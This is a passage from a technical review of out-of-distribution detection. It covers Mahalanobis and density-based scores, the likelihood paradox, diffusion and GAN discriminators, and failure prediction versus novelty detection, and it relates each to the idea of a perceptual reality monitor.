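Rescaling feature vectors also helps the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that nearly all vectors in a high-dimensional Gaussian class should have similar lengths. In several networks the lengths varied far more, and inputs with short feature vectors scored as familiar regardless of their content, including some plain black or single-coloured images. With one classifier, the original score failed on 14 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, while the rescaled version failed on none.

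*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a term for how much an input's distances to the class means vary. A familiar image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary widely. In the worked example, this variance is 0 at the midpoint and 20.25 at (0, 2), so the new term is evidence that the midpoint is unfamiliar.

The table gives the FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted) for ImageNet classifiers, averaged over five test sets. The first column of results comes from Müller and Hein's comparison and the second from Kim and Yoon's.

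| Score | 44 classifiers | 3 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 70.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 63.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | not tested |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | not tested | 44.7% |

Distance-based scores now clearly beat softmax confidence and energy on average, though the best of them still accepts over a third of unfamiliar images in one comparison and over two fifths in the other. Results also vary widely between networks. With one unusually trained ResNet-50, the original Mahalanobis score accepted 95.5% of unfamiliar images and the rescaled version 44.5%. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that performance could change sharply with a network's training data and fine-tuning, and that classification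 accuracy predicted it poorly.

### Feature collapse

Every score in this family is computed from a network's features, so two inputs with the same features receive the same score, whatever the formula. These scores therefore cannot detect unfamiliar inputs that the network maps onto the features of familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse.

Ordinary training does little to prevent feature collapse. A network that only has to separate cats from trucks can discard whatever doesn't help with that task, including the details that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on cats, trucks and aeroplanes, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network's features can collapse even when it is accurate on familiar data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that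 were both about 99% accurate on a toy problem, although the features of one had collapsed.

A common remedy is to constrain the network f so that distances between features stay in rough proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound, with K_L above zero, stops different inputs from landing on the same features. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. Mukhoti and colleagues encouraged both properties by using networks with shortcut connections, which carry information past some layers, and limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, their Gaussian fit had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a score based on the softmax probabilities of an ordinary network.

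Keeping more information can hurt performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that forcing a digit classifier to encode colour made it perform worse on coloured digits. The remedy also creates a problem for a reality monitor. The more closely feature distances follow input distances, the more the score measures how unusual the input is, which is what the object requirement was meant to rule out.

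The Mahalanobis score depends only on the features z, so feature collapse can make it fail. A human reality monitor could still work, because it can also use other cues, such as whether the person is trying to imagine something.

### Does an unfamiliar state mean an unreliable one?

The Mahalanobis score comes closer to meeting the object requirement than scores read from a classifier's outputs, because it compares a first-order state with a summary of the same network's earlier states. In the worked example, the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.99 at both (0, 0) and (0, 2), because the second feature doesn't affect its output. If a fault inside the network moved a state from the first point to the second, the output wouldn't change, but the Mahalanobis score would rise from 0 to 16.

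Distance is sometimes associated with error. Adversarial images are designed to make a classifier give wrong answers, so a score that detects them detects unreliable states. For one strong attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lee and colleagues' full method had an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.822 for an earlier measure. The method still reached 0.939 after tuning on a different, simpler attack.

But the formula does not connect distance with error in general. Engineers check a classifier's accuracy on images like those it learned from, so the accuracy of a state far from all earlier ones is untested. That is a reason for caution, but the state may still be accurate. A familiar state should be trusted only if its usual cause produced it this time. Suppose the fault had moved the state from (0, 0) to (6, 0) instead. The network would represent an object of the second class when none was present, and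 the score would be 0, the lowest possible. The same problem arises when face-selective neurons fire with no face present.

Tests on a classifier's own mistakes support the same conclusion. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on several image datasets. Scores based on output probabilities were best at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, while scores based on features became more competitive at spotting images very unlike the training data.

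Signal strength is another problem. Weak activity is typical of imagination, so it should make a reality monitor less likely to classify a signal as real. If the length of the feature vector roughly corresponds to signal strength, the original Mahalanobis score often does the reverse, because in many networks it rates short vectors as familiar. Mahalanobis++ and the nearest-neighbour method discard the length.

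The covariance matrix S measures how features vary from one cat photograph to another, which sets the scale for judging whether a departure is large. It doesn't supply the estimate of noise that Michel's monitor needs, because it doesn't measure how much the representation of a single photograph would fluctuate. In an ordinary classifier, that representation doesn't fluctuate at all.

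## Density models and the discriminators of generative adversarial networks

The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to a classifier's features. Density models instead learn the distribution of whole inputs, such as images, usually without labels. Given an image x, a density model returns a likelihood p(x), which should be high where training images cluster and low where they are rare. A detector flags inputs with low likelihood.

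Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a more likely image.

Other detectors use reconstruction error. A generative model compresses an image, or adds noise to it, and then tries to restore the original. If x̂ is the restored image, the score is the squared difference:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$$

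The assumption is that a model restores familiar images better because it learned from images like them.

### The likelihood paradox

Likelihood can fail badly as a test of familiarity. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Encoding new CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension, but encoding pictures of house numbers took only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave the house numbers, which were not in its training data, densities higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300.

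A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothing (1.833 against 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely). Models trained on faces or on ImageNet gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new images from their own datasets, and two other types of density model had the same problem. Averaging five Glow models did not help. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than new house numbers.

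Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to how much the pixels vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs' distribution, where the density is high. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey raised an image's likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

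This is a problem for a reality monitor because imagined scenes tend to produce weaker activity than seen ones. If weakening a signal also raises its likelihood in the brain, a monitor that relied on likelihood would rate imagined scenes as more real than seen ones.

### Correcting for complexity and background

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the excessive influence of complexity. Simple images get high likelihoods whatever the model learned from. The proposed correction uses an ordinary image compressor, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the measure of complexity as the size of the compressed file, L(x), in bits per dimension. Subtracting it from the model's own figure gives the score:

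$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here d is the number of values in the image. Suppose the compressor uses 6 bits per dimension for a photograph and 3 for a house number. With Glow's averages, the scores are 3.464 − 6 = −2.536 for the photograph and 2.389 − 3 = −0.611 for the house number, so the house number is now correctly scored as more unusual.

A compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to images, so this score compares two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) makes the comparison explicit by training a second, background model on randomly altered training data. The alterations destroy meaningful structure but leave general statistics largely intact, so dividing one likelihood by the other removes much of the effect of those statistics. In detecting DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.755 and depended much less on GC-content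 (the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence) than plain likelihood did.

### Typicality

Another explanation is that the most likely point in a distribution can be extremely unlike its samples. Take a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, where each coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -50\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

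where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 100 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so a typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 100 and lies about 10 units from the origin. Its log density is lower than the origin's by 100/2 = 50 nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

Samples still almost never land near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. In 100 dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, and the density near the origin is higher by far too little to compensate. About one sample in 10¹⁵ falls within 5 units of the origin, while about 95% lie in a thin shell between 8.6 and 11.4 units away.

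Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether an input's log density is close to the average, rather than whether it is high. For the Gaussian, the test statistic is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|100 - \lVert x\rVert^2\big|$$

This is 0 on the shell and 50 at the origin, so the test rejects the origin, the point with the highest density. But a point with one coordinate equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 0 also scores 0, although a coordinate 10 standard deviations from the mean is practically impossible. The test uses only the density, so it can't distinguish between points with the same density.

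The test works best on batches of inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that wrongly rejected about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house numbers and 100% of batches of ten. When Glow was trained on faces, CIFAR images had almost the same average log density as faces, so the test could not separate them. A reality monitor has to judge each percept as it comes, so it couldn't wait for ten from the same source.

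### Density depends on the coordinates

Better models would not remove all of these problems, because density depends on how the data are measured. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres. Every tile has the same density, 0.5, if we measure side length. If we measure area instead, a tile with side s has density 1/(4s), so a half-metre tile has a density of 0.5 and a 1.5-metre tile has a density of about 0.17. A detector that flags low density would therefore treat the same tiles alike if it used side length, but single out the large ones if it used area.

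Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. If z = f(x) describes the same inputs in new coordinates, without losing information, the density changes according to

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\lvert \det J_f(x)\rvert}$$

where the determinant measures how much f stretches space around x. Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates chosen to describe it. Yet under mild conditions there are coordinates in which the whole distribution becomes uniform. Every point then has the same density, and typicality tests fail too. Other coordinates give each point almost any density one likes. It is even possible to exchange the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

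Ordinary colour values can cause the problem even without a specially designed transformation. In one example, nearly all the pixels in a picture are near-black and a few are white. The white pixels are rare but fall within a tiny range of colours, while the black ones spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two can have equal densities. A perfect density model would then classify the white pixels as normal and flag a certain shade of dark grey. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) likewise found in simulations that density-based searches can fail after a change of coordinates.

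Density can still be useful in a particular application, since some coordinates suit a task well. But the argument shows that the choice of coordinates involves assumptions about what counts as abnormal. This matters for a monitor of internal states because a network's features are one of many sets of coordinates that could carry the same information.

Density ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But they need a second distribution, which amounts to a guess about where the anomalies come from. Li and colleagues likewise point out that p(x) alone does not give the probability that x came from a different distribution.

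### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in small steps. During training, the network learns to predict the original image from a copy with random noise added. Detectors can use the model's likelihood, its reconstruction error, and its many internal activations.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that input complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models too. Reconstruction error usually works better, but Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain how it can also be lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones.

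In a one-dimensional version of their example, familiar inputs are either −1 or +1, equally often, and an unfamiliar input is 0. After heavy noise is added, the input carries little information about whether the original was −1 or +1, so the denoiser minimizes its expected squared error by outputting a value close to 0, the average. The squared error is then about 1 for the familiar inputs but close to 0 for the unfamiliar one, because the unfamiliar input is equal to that average.

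An earlier detector from an overlapping group, *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead measures uncertainty by estimating how widely the possible clean images spread around the denoiser's best guess. In the toy example, this spread is largest for inputs halfway between −1 and +1. Shoushtari and colleagues also argued that denoising error is larger on average for unfamiliar images. Their proof shows only that a denoiser trained on familiar images does worse on unfamiliar images than one trained on the unfamiliar images would. A detector needs to compare a denoiser's error on unfamiliar images with its error on familiar ones, and the error on unfamiliar images can still be lower if they are easy enough to denoise.

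DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's intermediate features. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how far the features move. The table shows AUROCs from Javid and colleagues, with the average over 12 pairs of image sets. All the scores except the typicality test use a diffusion model.

| Score | CIFAR-10 familiar, house numbers unfamiliar | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | Average |
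|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.545 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.576 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.538 | 0.701 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

The best detector now easily separates the two datasets that exposed the likelihood paradox, but similar photographs remain hard to tell apart. The complexity correction gave no benefit here.

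Likelihood does better in some other fields. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that a diffusion model's likelihoods for molecular complexes matched independent measures of how unfamiliar the complexes were. Separately trained models also made larger errors on low-likelihood sets, so low likelihood gave some warning of unreliable predictions.

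Most of these scores still don't meet the object requirement, because p(x) and reconstruction error assess the input and not a state that represents it. DUO comes closer by measuring how an internal state responds to small disturbances of the input image. If small disturbances would greatly change the state, that might be a reason to trust it less. But because the disturbances are applied to an image, the score wouldn't show whether the network had produced the state without one.

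A deeper problem is that the brain may produce imagery from the same model of the world that it uses to judge familiarity. Samples from a good density model are typical of that model, so a typicality test will accept nearly all of them. The test would then accept the imagery that a reality monitor has to catch.

### The discriminator in a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the system's own outputs from real data. In the original design, described in *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), a generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator, D, receives either a generated image or a training image and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator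 makes more mistakes. The paper compares the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters.

The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data be the density of real images and p_gen the density of generated ones. With equal numbers of each, training the discriminator maximises

$$V(D) = \int \Big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]\,dx$$

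An unrestricted discriminator can take any value at each x, so we can maximise the expression in brackets one point at a time. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_gen(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is

$$\frac{a}{y} - \frac{b}{1-y}$$

This is zero when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so the point is a maximum, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

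If an image has density 0.02 among real images and 0.08 among generated ones, D* = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. If the two kinds are equally common, the image is four times as likely to be generated as real. If nine out of ten images were real, the probability that this one is real would be 0.018/(0.018 + 0.008), or about 0.69, so it would more likely be real than generated. A brain's monitor would likewise have to account for how often its signals come from outside.

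D* depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so it stays the same when the coordinates change. The generator supplies the second density, which is a natural choice for a reality monitor because the system itself creates the errors that the monitor must catch.

When the generator is perfect, p_gen equals p_data, D* is 1/2 everywhere, and the discriminator can only guess. A reality monitor that judged only the content of a signal would face the same limit if imagination became a perfect copy of perception. It would then need other cues, such as voluntary control.

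Discriminators are not reliable novelty detectors. Where the data density and the generator density are both zero, the formula for the optimal discriminator D* gives 0/0, and the proof leaves D* undefined. An image unlike both the training data and the generator's output could therefore receive any score.

"Real" also has a narrower meaning in a GAN than in the theory. The discriminator assesses whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it shows what is present now. A photograph of a dog that died years ago counts as real. A person's memory of that dog could be accurate in every detail, but the monitor should still not tag it as current perception.

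### Gershman's generative adversarial brain

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, adapts a later kind of GAN in which the discriminator judges pairs. Each pair consists of sensory data x and a percept z, which is an interpretation of the causes of that data. The pairs come from two sources:

- In perception, the world supplies the data x, and a feedforward pathway infers the percept z from it.
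- In simulation, the brain draws a percept z from its prior expectations, and a feedback pathway produces simulated data x to match.

If P(x) is the distribution of real data, P(z) is the prior over percepts, and G is the generator's contribution, the same derivation as before gives the best discriminator:

$$D^*(x,z) = \frac{P(x)\,G(z\mid x)}{P(x)\,G(z\mid x) + P(z)\,G(x\mid z)}$$

This is the probability that the pair came from perception. It also falls to chance level when the two routes produce pairs with the same distribution.

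Judging pairs brings the discriminator closer to the object requirement, because it then assesses an internal interpretation as well as an image. An ordinary discriminator receives only an image, so it can't check whether the image was interpreted correctly. However, the pair version learns to identify where a pair came from, which isn't quite the same as whether the percept is accurate. Suppose the eyes receive an image of an empty room but a fault produces the percept of a face. Training doesn't directly prepare the discriminator for such faults, because neither route normally generates this mismatched pair. Both terms in the formula are therefore tiny, and the output depends on which happens to be smaller.

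Gershman proposes that people experience the perceptual content that the discriminator classifies as real. One motivating case is patterned wallpaper, which looks detailed even at the edge of vision, where the eyes pick up little detail. Yet nobody seems to see the wallpaper behind their head, however sure they are that it continues there. In the model, this is because the discriminator classifies simulations of the visual periphery as real, but not simulations of what lies behind us. Like Lau's theory, the model separates experience from confident belief, but it assumes the difference between the two simulations rather than deriving it.

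In this model, delusions arise when a faulty generator produces strange content and a faulty discriminator accepts it. This would explain why some people have abnormal responses to familiar faces without forming delusions about them, while people with Capgras syndrome believe that impostors have replaced their relatives. If the model is right, damage to the discriminator should also distort learning, because the brain would treat imagined events as real data.

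Gershman tentatively places the discriminator at the front of the prefrontal cortex. This area is active when people decide whether they saw an object or only imagined it, and it is less active during such tasks in people with schizophrenia. But judging the origin of a memory may involve a different mechanism from judging a current percept. Gershman calls the discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative".

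As Gershman acknowledges, the proposal is close to Lau's theory, because the discriminator represents whether a lower-level perceptual state is real or imagined. A GAN has two of the theory's main ingredients, an internal source of realistic signals and a mechanism that learns to tell them from external ones. It lacks a general system for belief and action that relies on the discriminator's output. An ordinary GAN uses that output only to train the two networks, and engineers usually discard the discriminator once the generator is good enough.

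## Unusual inputs versus wrong answers

Engineers usually look for unfamiliar inputs because they want to know when to distrust a model's answer, and they hope that an unfamiliar input is a sign of a wrong answer. But novelty detection only separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while failure prediction is the different task of separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A reality monitor's verdict has to depend on how reliable a perceptual state is, so it matters which task a detector performs.

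### How far apart the tasks can be

Suppose a classifier labels 800 familiar images and 200 novel ones. The novel images show known kinds of objects in new conditions, such as cars at night, so the classifier can still label them correctly. It mislabels 80 of the familiar images and 50 of the novel ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Novel | 150 | 50 | 200 |
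| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 novel images and nothing else. If engineers discard every flagged reading, they remove 50 of the 130 errors but also lose 150 correct readings, and the 80 errors on familiar images remain. The error rate among the readings they keep is 10%, down from 13%. With a perfect failure predictor, they would discard only the 130 errors and keep all 870 correct readings.

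We can also grade the novelty detector as if it were a failure predictor. It flags 50 of the 130 misread images and 150 of the 870 correctly read ones. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{50}{130}-\frac{150}{870}\right)\approx 0.61$$

The same detector has an AUROC of 1 at novelty detection.

The result depends on the kind of novelty. If the 200 novel images showed objects that have no label in the classifier, the classifier would misread all of them. The detector would then catch 200 of the 280 errors without discarding any correct readings, though it would still miss the 80 errors on familiar images.

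### One score for both tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel defined detecting wrong answers and detecting unusual inputs as separate problems and tested softmax confidence on both. The results were similar for images. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC was 0.87 for detecting the classifier's own errors and 0.91 for detecting pictures of unrelated scenes.

With text, the scores for detecting wrong answers and unusual inputs diverged. A classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting its own errors and 0.95 for detecting reviews of other products. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by subject scored 0.89 for its errors but only 0.75 for posts on subjects left out of its training. The part-of-speech tagger that barely distinguished weblogs from newspaper text, at 0.61, scored 0.96 for its own errors.

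Later researchers mostly worked on one task or the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques tuned for OOD detection generally did poorly at detecting failures.

### Declining to answer

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most work on OOD detection has the stated aim of catching a classifier's mistakes but tests detectors against an outlier label, which records whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Testing for that aim requires a failure label, which records whether the classifier got the image wrong. The usual test even rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier misclassified.

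Failures are also easier to label than outliers. Jaeger and colleagues imagine testing a classifier of apes and bears on a breed of ape missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether this ape is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier labeled it an ape.

Their preferred test comes from selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example above, the perfect novelty detector gives a coverage of 80% and a risk of 10%. To avoid depending on one threshold, Jaeger and colleagues average the risk over every level of coverage u, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve:

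$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{risk}(u)\,du$$

A lower AURC is better. For example, a model's answers on four images, ranked from most to least confident, might be right, right, wrong and right. Answering only the first image, or only the first two, gives a risk of 0. Answering the first three gives 1/3, and answering all four gives 1/4, so the AURC, the average of these four risks, is about 0.15. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be about 0.06. If all four answers were right, it would be 0 regardless of how the scores ranked them.

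AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the confidence scores, which is useful because some methods change the classifier they are meant to check. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than a method that averages the softmax output over 50 runs with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, so that method had the better (lower) AURC, 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073.

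Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from both traditions on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. OOD detection methods worked best on new classes that looked very different from the training images. The table gives the AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
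|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.255 | 0.222 |

Earlier comparisons may have understated the baseline's performance. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, confidences very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, which leaves those images tied in the ranking. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this rounding cut the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859.

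### Monitors that target the model's errors

Safety engineers use the term runtime monitor for a component that checks a system while it operates and blocks dangerous outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor for a neural network should target the network's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

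$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An input x is out of a model's scope when the model's output differs from Ω(x), the correct answer for x. Two classifiers trained on the same data can have different scopes, even though the same inputs are out of distribution for both.

Whether an input is out of distribution is also less clearly defined than whether an answer is wrong. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the images left the training distribution.

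They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The tests covered 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs. Even when the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of errors in most tests, and it did worse with altered or adversarial images. The percentage depends on the mix of familiar and OOD images. Adding more images of new classes would raise the share of errors caught, but the detector would still miss just as many errors on familiar images.

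Six real detectors also ranked differently on the two tasks, so OOD detection results were not a reliable guide to the best error monitor. One easy improvement was to define "normal" for the monitor using only the training images that the network got right, so that "normal" meant images the network handles correctly rather than all images it was trained on. For a detector that draws boxes around familiar features, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and left precision at 68%.

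Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put both kinds of monitor into one system. Their network locates the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft, and made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. An OOD monitor compared each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with those of the training pictures. A model-scope monitor compared the network's activations just before the output with those from its correct detections. Each caught about a fifth of the errors, but the OOD monitor rejected more images that the network had got right (15.0% of all images, compared with 6.6% for the model-scope monitor).

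The full system had a third monitor, which checked that the aircraft was within its planned approach. Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the readings were correct. Dario and colleagues consider that rate too high for use in aircraft.

### Do detectors even detect novelty?

Even if the arguments so far are right, OOD detectors might still be good at their own task. Li and colleagues dispute this, because neither unusual features nor an uncertain label shows that an input comes from a different distribution. In their experiments, they look for cases where an input's features or label uncertainty wrongly indicate which distribution it came from.

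For feature-based scores, Li and colleagues first tested how well familiar and unfamiliar inputs could be separated using the features at all. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both kinds of features. A real detector has no such examples. They treat the oracle's remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based method. This is only an estimate, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one can't. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly for any of four ImageNet classifiers.

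The most extreme overlap was the feature collapse in the small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network was about 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost coincided with its features for cats.

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, a detector may not use the right parts of them. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation and kept whichever number worked best on the unfamiliar images. This improved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers could not choose them in advance. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, brought little or no improvement for vision transformers.

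Logit-based scores fail when a classifier is unsure about familiar images or confident about unfamiliar ones. The scores separated ImageNet photographs with several possible labels from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, and a small car-and-truck classifier was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

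These failures were common. Across 14 classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the images at the usual 95% threshold, and the other logit-based scores did little better.

Some of these results don't count against failure prediction. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have only one official label, so low confidence is a fair warning that the classifier's answer might not match it. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, its softmax confidence accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs taken from image captions. These pairs pose the same task as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of them correctly. A failure predictor should accept the pairs that the model got right, even though a novelty detector should reject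 them all.

### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues found that none of the usual remedies removed the problem. Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD.

Training on outliers improved detection for most new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues see a conflict between designing image classifiers to give the same answer when the lighting or position changes and then using the same outputs to detect that something changed.

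A more direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They accept that this approach can work when engineers know what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect.

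Scale helped more. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence accepted 77.4% of the images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. Even with the large network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector's was lower still. Across 54 classifiers, accuracy predicted detection well up to about 75% and less well above that. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar turning point. Some of the best-scoring classifiers did well because they had already trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so the test images were not new to them.

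Ensembles measure disagreement among separately trained networks, as a sign that the training data are not enough to determine which network is right. Li and colleagues argue that training on more data of the familiar kind would reduce this disagreement without making unfamiliar inputs any less common. They illustrated this with a related method that keeps a range of possible weights for a network's last layer. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse. The argument is most convincing for a single layer like this one, because larger networks that agree on all the familiar data may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

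Generative models have a different difficulty, which is that a model can fit the familiar data worse and yet detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it assigns low density to inputs far from 0 in either direction. We can calculate that scoring inputs by this distance gives an AUROC of 0.855. If we move the model's centre far to the left, it fits the familiar data badly. But distance from the centre now ranks the inputs from left to right, and the AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest that any score can achieve here.

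The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted familiar images less and less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet also failed badly at detecting textures, and it often reconstructed them accurately from noisy copies.

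One problem is that a density model also captures distinctions that are irrelevant to detecting unusual inputs. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, with the cats divided evenly among ten breeds and the dogs among a thousand. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would correctly rate each dog breed as a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, but this would not help it recognise an aeroplane as unusual.

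### The case for detecting novelty

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a failure predictor is reliable only for the kinds of failure its designers thought to test. The best evidence for this comes from Dario and colleagues, who corrupted the runway pictures with heavy random noise. The network made errors on 81.6% of the corrupted pictures. The OOD monitor, which uses only the picture, caught all of these errors. The model-scope monitor caught about 6%, perhaps because it relied on activations from the network that the noise had disrupted.

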